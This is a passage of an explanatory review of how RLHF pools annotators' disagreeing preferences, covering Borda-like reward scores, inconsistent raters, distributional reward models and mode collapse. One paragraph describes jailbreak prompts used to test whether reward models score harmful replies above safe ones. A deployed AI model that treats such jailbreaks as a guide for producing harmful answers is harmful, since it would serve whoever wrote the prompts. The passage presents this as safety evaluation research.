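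Annotators can also provide evidence about something outside the company. If the question is factual, such as whether a stated dose of medicine is correct, the company should look for expertise, and the jury theorem can justify a majority vote. If the question is what a community thinks, the answer is how opinion is split. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, a majority label of "offensive" leaves out the 40% who don't, so Coyne argues that the company should record the percentage. Coyne classes Anthropic's early dataset under evidence because the company mostly left its criteria to the workers' judgement.

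In the third role, authority, annotators act as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the company because its members represent the public and the company has agreed to be bound. Coyne thinks this suits political questions, such as when a chatbot should decline to take a side. Legislatures usually settle disputes by majority rule, but he treats it only as a starting point. People have more reason to accept losing a vote if they have a chance of winning others. A minority that loses on every question lacks that reason, so its votes may deserve extra weight.

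Combining these roles can be incoherent, because a company cannot claim that its annotators speak for the public if it has removed the ones who disagreed with its staff. Coyne also warns that such a claim could shift responsibility for the model's behaviour onto annotators when the company has kept most of the control. Vague instructions can leave annotators unsure whether to judge an answer "harmless" by company policy, personal judgement or public opinion. Coyne suggests that this uncertainty may explain some of the low agreement rates in published work.

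For questions of style, Coyne mostly favours extension, because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk to people. On this view, OpenAI would be entitled to prefer river metaphors. But a designer might instead want a model to use many different metaphors, and comparisons between two answers convey that preference poorly. An annotator could make the same choice as the designer on every pair, picking the river each time because it is slightly better, and the labels would still not show that the designer wanted variety.

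### Preferences that change from one day to the next

Voting and Coyne's three roles both raise the question of how to combine different people's judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether each person has a stable judgement to combine. They used two datasets that record who gave each rating. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 annotators in the United States rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100.

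One person in PRISM gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot says hello back and offers to help. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of these, including the greeting, the person had no real opinion, and that in another 14 the person had formed an opinion on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. For example, someone gave a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, the proportions do not show how common such ratings are overall.

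PluriHarms gives a better idea of how often people rate equivalent requests differently. It contains three pairs of requests that, in the researchers' view, ask for the same thing in different words. The same person's ratings within a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The wording may have affected others' ratings too, since the averages for these two requests were 80 and 65.

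Because of this wavering, some of the 40% in a 60–40 split may be people who would choose the river if asked again tomorrow. A majority vote would then override fewer committed supporters of the thief than it seems to. But a model that always chose the river would still suit these people badly, because on some days they would prefer the thief. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one answer 75% of the time can have a real but weak preference, and they want developers to separate such cases from answers with no preference behind them.

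Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by grouping the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half would make the pooled judgement stricter as well as less noisy.

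The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of two separate counts. The researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and counting a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, and panels from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. Removing only the inconsistent annotators would then have changed about 11% of verdicts.

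The measure of inconsistency may also misjudge careful annotators, because prompts on the same theme are not equally harmful. An annotator who separates a mild question about privacy from a dangerous one will give more varied ratings within the theme, and may count as inconsistent. The filter could therefore remove some of the most discerning people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found that age, politics, education and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a company could not easily screen for it when hiring.

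### Datasets that keep each person's answers

These analyses were possible because the datasets had not reduced each item to a single label. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, on subjects they chose, and scored the replies. Because each score is linked to an anonymous participant, researchers can recalculate the results for different groups. Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the models depended partly on whose scores they counted.

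Community Alignment, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Annotators can only choose among the answers they see, and several answers from the same model are often so similar that none suits a person with unusual preferences. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write sets of deliberately different answers. In a related study of 15,000 people in the same countries, they found that people's preferences varied considerably more than the answers of 21 leading models.

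PluriHarms recorded annotators' personal traits as well as their ratings, and found that predictions tailored to individuals were more accurate than predictions of a consensus. All the prompts were in English and all the annotators were in the United States, so the dataset can show disagreement among Americans but not differences between cultures.

Keeping individual answers can also save money. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) set out to predict how opinion is distributed in a population. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand use an 11-point scale to answer the same 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives of other generations at holiday gatherings. They then used answers from up to 20 of the workers to predict the spread of answers among the other 19.

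One study compared simple averaging with a model trained on the pattern of individual scores. When every answer was reduced to one of two options, the trained model had almost no advantage. With five-point answers, it needed 44% fewer people to match the accuracy of averaging, and with the full 11 points it needed 54% fewer. Averaging wastes information because it estimates each part of the distribution separately. For example, to estimate how many people would score above +2, it counts only those who did, so it treats a score of −5 the same as a score of +1. The questions were about social attitudes, so the reduction might differ for ratings of chatbot answers.

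Fleisig and colleagues point out that detailed records can expose members of small groups, and that repeatedly asking the same minorities for their opinions can become a burden if the resulting systems don't serve them any better. They also cite Plank's 2022 observation that most studies that treat disagreement as useful information still test their models against averaged labels.

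## How a reward model averages people who disagree

Few datasets keep each person's answers separate as PRISM does, and a standard reward model would ignore that information anyway. When annotators disagree, the Bradley–Terry formula determines how the model combines their preferences into a score for each response.

### Scores that follow the average win rate

Suppose that annotators compare three metaphors for time: a thief, a river and a debt. 55% of them rank the thief first, the river second and the debt third, and the other 45% rank the river first, the debt second and the thief third. The thief beats each of its rivals by 55 to 45. The river wins only 45% of its comparisons with the thief, but it wins all of its comparisons with the debt.

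| Metaphor | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (thief) | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B (river) | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C (debt) | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

The last column gives the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these labels if annotators see each pair equally often, with the thief's score set to zero. The river scores highest, although 55% of annotators like the thief best.

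This happens because raising a response's score reduces the training penalty when the response wins more often than the score predicts, and lowering it does when the response wins less often. The fit is best when each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Because all the responses are compared against the same competitors, a higher average win rate requires a higher score. The scores can match every average and still be wrong about every pair. Here they imply that the river beats the thief 63% of the time (actually 45%), the river beats the debt 82% of the time (actually 100%), and the thief beats the debt 73% of the time (actually 55%).

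*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equality between predicted and actual win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the corresponding result for RLHF, that the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda counts. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same ranking determines which responses DPO makes more likely relative to the starting model.

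The result of Siththaranjan and colleagues depends on three conditions, none of which real training meets exactly. There must be enough comparisons to reveal the true win rates, the pairs must be drawn evenly, and the reward model must be able to give each response any score, independently of the others.

If the pairs are drawn unevenly, the scores follow a weighted Borda count, in which a win against a common response counts for more than a win against a rare one. In the example, the river scores highest only if the debt makes up more than a tenth of the responses drawn for comparison; below that, the thief scores highest. A company that filtered out weak responses before showing pairs to annotators could therefore change which good response wins, even if annotators' preferences stayed the same. Shirali and colleagues give a case in which raising a third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses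 the order of the other two. Collecting more labels would not help, because the reversal occurs even with unlimited data.

This sensitivity is hard to avoid because language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Ten paraphrases of the debt metaphor would count as ten opponents that the river always beats. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but someone still has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies.

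The condition about free scores fails because a reward model calculates every score from the text with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, the fitted model can score one response higher even when every annotator prefers the other. This happens when the parameters that best fit the rest of the data get that pair wrong. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

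### Which minorities the compromise protects

In the example, the compromise protects a minority. The thief is the last choice of 45% of annotators, while the river is nobody's last choice. If the company had first merged the labels for each pair by majority vote, the thief would have ranked first because it won both of its comparisons.

The protection weakens as the minority shrinks. If only 30% of annotators hold the second ranking, the river scores highest only when the debt makes up more than 40% of the responses drawn for comparison. If 10% hold it, the debt must make up more than 80%. A small group that hates the majority's favourite can keep it from the top only when most of the responses in the comparisons are ones that everybody ranks below the group's own choice.

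When there are only two responses, Borda always favors the majority's choice, because a response's average win rate is just the share of people who prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps US students from low-income families pay for college. Suppose that 80% of the customers are well off, find the information slightly annoying and lose 1 point each, while the other 20% badly need it and gain 10 points each. Including the information is worth an average of 1.2 points per student. But 80% of the labels go against it, so the reward model scores the response that includes it 1.39 lower than the one that leaves it out. The labels would be the same if the poorer students gained only a tenth of a point.

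The fitted scores therefore give too little weight to strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. For everyone, the value of each option below 0.8 equaled its number. From 0.8 upwards, an option was worth twice its number half the time and nothing the rest. Option 0.9 was therefore worth 0.9 on average, but its Borda count was only 0.5, the same as that of an option worth 0.4 to everyone. The scores they fitted to the simulated choices closely followed the Borda count, not the average value.

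Whether this is a fault depends on the case. It hurts the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They identify conditions under which the fitted scores do rank responses by average value. The main condition is that people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every response. This is plausible if the departures are careless errors, but much less so if some responses divide people and others don't.

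Critics usually complain that Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" and illustrate it with three equal-sized groups of readers. One group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. The margin is tiny, however. Medium summaries have an average win rate of 50.3%, and long and short ones each have 49.8%. Pooling alone would leave the three scores almost equal, and the effect on the model's summaries would depend on how strongly later training acted on small differences in score.

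They also looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as competing responses and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each one. Borda put the third answer first, although each group ranked it second or third. The fourth, "not at all likely", had the highest average value. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons also changed Borda's winner. The survey shows that the two rules can disagree on real opinions, but not how often they disagree on chatbot responses, because the respondents were describing their own plans.

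Borda also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 55% who like the thief best claimed to prefer the debt to the river, the river's average win rate would fall from 0.725 to 0.45, and the thief would win with 0.55. Paid annotators have little motive to coordinate, but a campaign group might if a company trained its model on public votes.

### How reward models score disputed pairs

These results concern idealised models with unlimited data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens in practice, using two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The earlier public versions contained only merged labels, and HelpSteer2's left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgements.

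A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause.

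| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
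| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

One pair that divided annotators by taste contained two recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". But annotators disagreed about length far more often than about taste. If pooling their labels makes responses more alike, the effect may show up in length and layout at least as much as in ideas. The percentages come from small samples, and the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text because the annotators did not explain their choices. When three researchers classified the same pairs independently, they agreed only moderately well.

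Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. The models gave similar score gaps to pairs on which people agreed and pairs on which they disagreed. A good model would give a wider gap when people agreed.

The researchers tested whether the size of the gap could identify the diverging pairs. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. Guessing would give 0.5. The model trained on majority votes from MultiPref scored 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. Two large public reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, scored 0.494 and 0.400.

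Training on every individual label did not solve the problem. It made the model less confident overall, reducing the average probability it gave to its preferred response from 79% to 67% on pairs with strong agreement, but its AUROC was 0.438. This is surprising because a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unmerged labels should give a smaller score gap to a pair that splits people 60–40 than to one that splits them 95–5. The discrepancy probably arises because the theory applies to responses whose labels the model has seen, while the test used new responses. To score these correctly, the model would have had to learn what divisive text looks like, and a single score cannot represent divisiveness separately. Pooled labels can therefore contain evidence of disagreement that the reward model does not carry over to new responses.

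AI judges had a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to compare the MultiPref responses, using the instructions from a popular benchmark. It named a winner about as often in the diverging pairs (73.8%) as in the pairs with strong agreement (73.1%). When people disagreed about whether to comply with a risky request, it chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A company that replaced annotators with such a judge would get consistent labels even on questions that divide people.

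### What anonymous labels cannot show

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not in the reward model's input. The most obvious example is the annotator's identity. Others are the annotator's mood that day and the instructions they were following. In principle, one could try to infer this context from the labels, but anonymous labels usually contain too little information.

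If 60% of labels favour the river over the thief, people may have fixed but different tastes, each person's choice may vary from one occasion to the next, or many people may have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of anonymous two-way choices can tell these cases apart, however many labels there are. Yet a company should respond differently to each. It might offer different answers to people whose tastes differ, average the labels when individuals' choices vary, and look more closely at pairs on which people had no preference.

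Asking annotators the same question twice separates lasting differences in taste from wavering. With a 60–40 split, two different annotators disagree 48% of the time whether their tastes are fixed or everyone wavers. But when one person answers twice, the answers never differ if that person's tastes are fixed, and differ 48% of the time if the person wavers. People with no preference pick at random, which looks like wavering, but letting annotators decline to choose identifies them. Saravanan and colleagues show that the two changes together separate all three cases. They tested this only on simulated data, and their proof assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. If annotators remembered their first answer and repeated it, their tastes would look more fixed than they are.

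Finding groups also requires several labels from the same person, on different pairs. Suppose that half of all annotators choose the thief over the river, and half choose a short answer over a long one. A company can tell whether the people who like the thief also like short answers only if the same people label both pairs. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of annotator types.

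Developers have often discarded this information. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) note that existing public datasets, including the one Anthropic released in 2022, typically lack annotator identifiers. With identifiers and several labels per item, their method can use correlations between people's answers to estimate how reliable each person is and to find groups that consistently differ from the majority. Their study used simulated crowds of 7 to 15 people teaching virtual robots to walk and run, and it assumed that most of the crowd wanted the same behaviour. That assumption is less reasonable when people are judging metaphors than when they are judging how a robot walks.

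### Predicting a spread of scores

One alternative needs no identifiers. Instead of a single score, the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model predicts an average μ and a spread s for each response, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

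Here Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, replaces σ. If the averages differ by 1, A wins 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2. The model can therefore represent a response as good on average but divisive.

One test of the method trained a reward model on a mixture of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, with nothing in the input to show which were which. The text could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels alone, 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% for the mixture. The low figure for the mixture correctly indicated that the input lacked important information.

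Training on the mixture also made the reward model more likely to prefer harmful replies than training on the harmlessness labels alone. The researchers collected jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired a safe reply with a harmful one for each. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of cases, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. The researchers then ranked replies by a pessimistic score, one that a reply would fall below only 1% of the time. With the better of their two distributional models, this reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%. That model judged helpfulness correctly 66.2% of the time, two percentage points below the ordinary model.

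This kind of caution is useful for dangerous requests, but it would probably make creative writing blander. A pessimistic score penalises any response that some people love and others hate, which may well include the thief. A company that wanted variety could instead use the predicted spread to find divisive responses and protect them.

Zhang and colleagues trained a distributional model on all of the individual judgements, including ties and strong preferences. On MultiPref, it predicted people's choices as well as the ordinary model did (66.4% against 66.3%) and was better at finding diverging pairs, with an AUROC of 0.615. The best AUROC on HelpSteer2 was 0.648, so these models would still rank a diverging pair and an agreed one in the wrong order more than a third of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which uses only wins and losses, reached 0.549 on MultiPref and predicted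 people's choices much less well. The improvement therefore required several detailed judgements for each pair. Even an accurate prediction of the spread does not show who disagrees, or whether the same people are always on the losing side.

### Raising the score of the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, try to identify groups of annotators with similar preferences and then improve the language model for the group it serves worst. They start with a fixed number of reward models and a dataset that records who gave each label. They assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrain each reward model on its annotators' labels, and repeat until the assignments stop changing. Then, at each step of training the language model, they find the group with the lowest average reward and update the model to raise that reward.

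To show why this might be needed, they trained single reward models on two simulated groups with conflicting tastes. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the first group's choices with 66.8% accuracy and the second's with 70.4%. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 48.8%, slightly worse than a coin toss. At ten to one, accuracy was 42% for the second group and 71.6% for the first.

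They then compared language models trained in each way with the model they had started from, using GPT-4 as the judge. For the same pair of groups, the MaxMin model won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A model trained on a single reward, with the first group ten times as large, won 55.1% and 45.1%. The smaller group gained a lot and the larger one lost nothing, a surprisingly good result that may partly reflect the small scale of the test. It used only 50 prompts, so differences of several points could be chance. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators, following written descriptions of what each group liked. The researchers had created the two groups themselves, and real annotators are unlikely to divide so neatly.

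Some tastes can also be satisfied together. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the MaxMin model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. But no single metaphor can satisfy both people who want only the river and people who want only the thief. If each group gets 1 point for its favourite and nothing for the other, the best policy for the worst-off group is to use each metaphor half of the time. This would preserve variety, but the thief would appear in half of the answers even if only one person in ten liked it.

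Shirali and colleagues' deeper objection is that the data alone cannot identify the worst-off group. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off. Someone therefore has to decide what score represents equal treatment. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores avoids this problem, and they favour the plain average across people.

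The average has problems too. Anonymous labels are not enough to determine it, for the same reason that they are not enough to determine how much the Pell Grant matters. And since a Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose, a decisive annotator can count for more than a hesitant one who cares just as much. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can get closer to the average if each label comes with another label from the same person. Reaching the average exactly without a separate reward model is harder. Even if every type of person labeled every pair, a version of DPO that reliably reached the average could learn only from the pairs on which all types agree.

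MaxMin training also takes a lot of compute. According to *MPO* (2025), it requires several reward models and repeated reinforcement learning updates, and balancing competing objectives can make training unstable.

### Reward models for groups and individuals

A company can also keep its reward models separate instead of combining them into one score. The simplest way is to train one for each group of annotators, but the company then has to choose the groups. It can sort people by age, country or politics, which assumes that these traits predict what they want from a chatbot. Or it can use an algorithm to sort them by their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues did, but someone usually has to set the number of groups in advance. With two groups, people who share an unusual taste are likely to end up in whichever larger group resembles them most, and the others in that group will outvote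 them.

Personal reward models avoid drawing these boundaries, but few people will label enough pairs to train one from scratch. Chhan and colleagues cite a personalised method that used 7,500 pairs per user. Low-rank reward models need far less. As Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, explains, they assume that people's tastes are different mixtures of a few shared ingredients. Training on labels from many identified annotators produces a small set of basic scoring functions, v₁ to v_K, and a set of weights for each person. Person n's score for a response is

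r_n = w_n1 v₁ + w_n2 v₂ + … + w_nK v_K

Describing a new user takes only K weights, one for each basic function, and Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate them. But the functions come from the original annotators, so if none of them cared about originality, no choice of weights is likely to describe a user who does. The functions also may not match qualities a person could name, such as brevity or warmth, so it may be hard to tell what is missing.

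Freedman uses personal reward models as a jury. The language model writes several answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The company can then choose and publish the rule, instead of using Borda by default. In tests with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, both the rule and the jury's make-up substantially affected which answer won. In the example of the three metaphors, a jury split 55–45 would choose the thief if the answer with the most first choices won, but the river under Borda. If six jurors in a hundred moved from the larger camp to the smaller, the river would win under both rules. The people who select the jury therefore have much of the power that annotators have in ordinary RLHF.

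A jury that always picks one winner may still return the same metaphor every time. Halpern and colleagues describe keeping a collection of models that together reproduce the pattern of people's choices, and picking one at random for each answer. With the original split, the thief metaphor would appear in about 55% of answers and the river metaphor in about 45%. They suggest that this would be especially useful in creative work. It would work poorly for factual questions, because it would repeat common misconceptions.

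If the company instead matches each user to a personal model, people with different tastes can get different metaphors, but each person may keep getting the same one. Halpern and colleagues warn that such personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

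## How optimisation turns a majority preference into near-uniform output

A reward model trained on everyone's pooled labels can still support more than one answer. If 60% of annotators prefer a river metaphor to one about a thief, the best-fitting scores differ by only about 0.41. A language model could match those scores by writing about rivers 60% of the time and thieves 40% of the time. Maximising the score favours dropping the thief metaphor entirely, because always giving the highest-scoring answer produces a higher average score than mixing in anything else. Only the KL penalty counteracts this effect.

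### From a 60–40 split to 98%

In the best possible model, a response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / β). For two responses A and B, this gives

odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose that a share p of annotators prefers A. A Bradley–Terry model that fits their labels exactly has σ(r(A) − r(B)) = p, so the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Substituting this gap into the formula gives

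odds of A over B = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent result for both RLHF and DPO. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training typically raises the annotators' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the trained model would give A if the starting model gave A and B equally often.

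| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.1% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

If 60% of annotators prefer A (p = 0.6), the odds in favour of A are 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A in about 58 of every 59 answers. Only β = 1 reproduces the annotators' split.

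The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Some developers set β far lower than 0.01. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, the higher-scoring answer ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

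Pooling and maximising have separate effects, as the three metaphors for time show. Although 55% of annotators liked the thief best, pooling put the river first, with scores of 0.53 for the river, 0 for the thief and −0.99 for the debt. How far maximising then favours the river depends on β. From an even start, a model trained with β = 1 would use the river 55% of the time, the thief 33% and the debt 12%. With β = 0.1, it would use the river more than 99% of the time.

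The same arithmetic applies to the readers who disagreed about summary length. Medium summaries had the highest average win rate, but only by half a percentage point. If a model began with equal shares of short, medium and long summaries, it would write medium ones a little over a third of the time at β = 0.1 and more than 60% of the time at β = 0.01.

### Words and styles can collapse as values do

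The formula applies whether A and B are opposing political views, two metaphors or two synonyms. Slocum and colleagues consider someone with no strong preference between two synonyms. A reward model would predict a nearly even split, yet they expect the trained model to choose one of the words nearly all the time. They cite work by Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, who found that words ChatGPT uses heavily became much more common in academic papers after its release. This shows that ChatGPT uses certain words disproportionately often, but not that preference labels are the cause.

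How strongly training concentrates output on one synonym depends on β and on how evenly annotators split. If they split exactly 50–50, training leaves the synonyms' starting odds unchanged. A 51–49 preference shifts those odds modestly at β = 0.1 and drastically at β = 0.01.

Chance can create the imbalance. If 100 annotators with no real preference each choose between two words, the split will be at least as lopsided as 55–45 over a third of the time. Optimising on a 55–45 split at β = 0.1 would raise the favoured word's share from 50% to 88%, even though a different 100 people might have favoured the other word. Annotators also usually judge whole responses rather than compare synonyms directly, so a word can gain from appearing in responses that won for other reasons.

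### What the proofs assume

Slocum and colleagues' proof assumes that the reward model fits the population's preferences exactly and that training reaches the exact optimum. For more than two responses, it also assumes that people's choices follow the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to longer lists. Under these assumptions, the trained model favours the response that the most people rank first, apart from the influence of the starting model. In the example of the three metaphors, people's choices don't follow the Plackett–Luce model. The thief would dominate if only first choices counted, but the river dominates under the fitted scores. The response that training favours is therefore not always the one that the most people would name as their favourite.

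Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. This can mislead, because dropping the penalty makes the problem worse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that with no penalty at all, a 51–49 preference produces a model that gives A every time. Slocum and colleagues have a narrower complaint, which depends on splitting the penalty into two parts:

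−KL = entropy of the trained model − cross-entropy with the starting model

The entropy term rewards variety, and the cross-entropy term penalises responses the starting model would rarely have written. Because β multiplies both terms, a developer who lowers it to let the model move further from the starting model's behaviour also weakens the incentive for variety.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same split to prove that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every response the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. That guarantee is too weak to matter to a user, because with an 80–20 preference and β = 0.1, the minority's answer appears about once in a million responses.

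Xiao and colleagues focus more on the starting model. They show that even with a perfect reward model and β = 1, training can leave minority preferences with almost no influence, which they call "preference collapse". Suppose the starting model writes about the river 90% of the time, but 60% of annotators prefer the thief. At β = 1, the trained model would write about the thief in only 14% of its answers. Replacing KL with other common divergences does not remove this bias. The proof assumes that the language model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one.

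To test whether starting models are so lopsided, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model often gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were more balanced. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words) and so shrinks rapidly as the response gets longer. This makes the test a poor measure of how likely the model is to express a given idea. A particular long thief metaphor may be far less likely than a particular short river metaphor simply because there are many more ways to write a long one, and thief metaphors as a group could still be common.

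GX-Chen and colleagues analyse the distribution that training aims for. They call it unimodal, or single-peaked, when one good answer takes most of the probability and other good answers get little. This happens in two common situations. If scores differ and β is small, the highest-scoring answer dominates. If good answers have equal scores, as when a program marks every correct solution 1, training doesn't change their odds relative to each other, so a correct but rare answer remains rare whatever the value of β.

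When the rarer answer scores higher, β determines which answer dominates. In the example with the river at 90%, the trained model would use both metaphors equally often at a β of about 0.18. It would favour the river at higher values and the thief at lower ones.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. At the exact optimum, both numbers would have kept their starting odds, so equal scores alone cannot explain the runs that settled on 2. Something in the training process must have contributed too.

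Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study that process. Expected return is another name for expected reward. They show that, in idealised training without a penalty, the logarithm of the odds of outcome i over outcome j changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains probability faster, so its lead grows. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, even when rewards are equal, and that a KL penalty merely opposes it.

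Optimisation does not always produce near-uniform output. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities stay the same. If two good answers compete with a bad one, the more common good answer gains probability over the other, but more and more slowly as the bad answer disappears. For example, if the good answers start at 50% and 30% and the bad one at 20%, the formula puts the good ones at about 78% and 21% by the time the bad one has fallen to 1%. The balance between the good answers is seriously reduced, but the output is still far from uniform. Adding a KL penalty also changes the objective, so that at the new optimum every answer keeps some probability.

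One of their experiments suggests how a model's ideas could collapse into one even when the rewards are equal. A program moved through a grid towards two destinations with the same reward, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. With the standard training method, the program found both destinations early on but eventually went nearly always to the one with 35 routes. A familiar metaphor may have a similar advantage if the model has more ways to phrase it.

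Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, that the narrowing comes from the form of KL divergence used in reinforcement learning, which lets the model concentrate on some parts of its target and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that a flexible enough model can match the whole target with either form of KL, so the target itself has to change. Their change to the rewards worked with both forms in their tests, which favours their view. But the runs that settled on 2 show that a model can also miss its target.

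### Where real training departs from the formula

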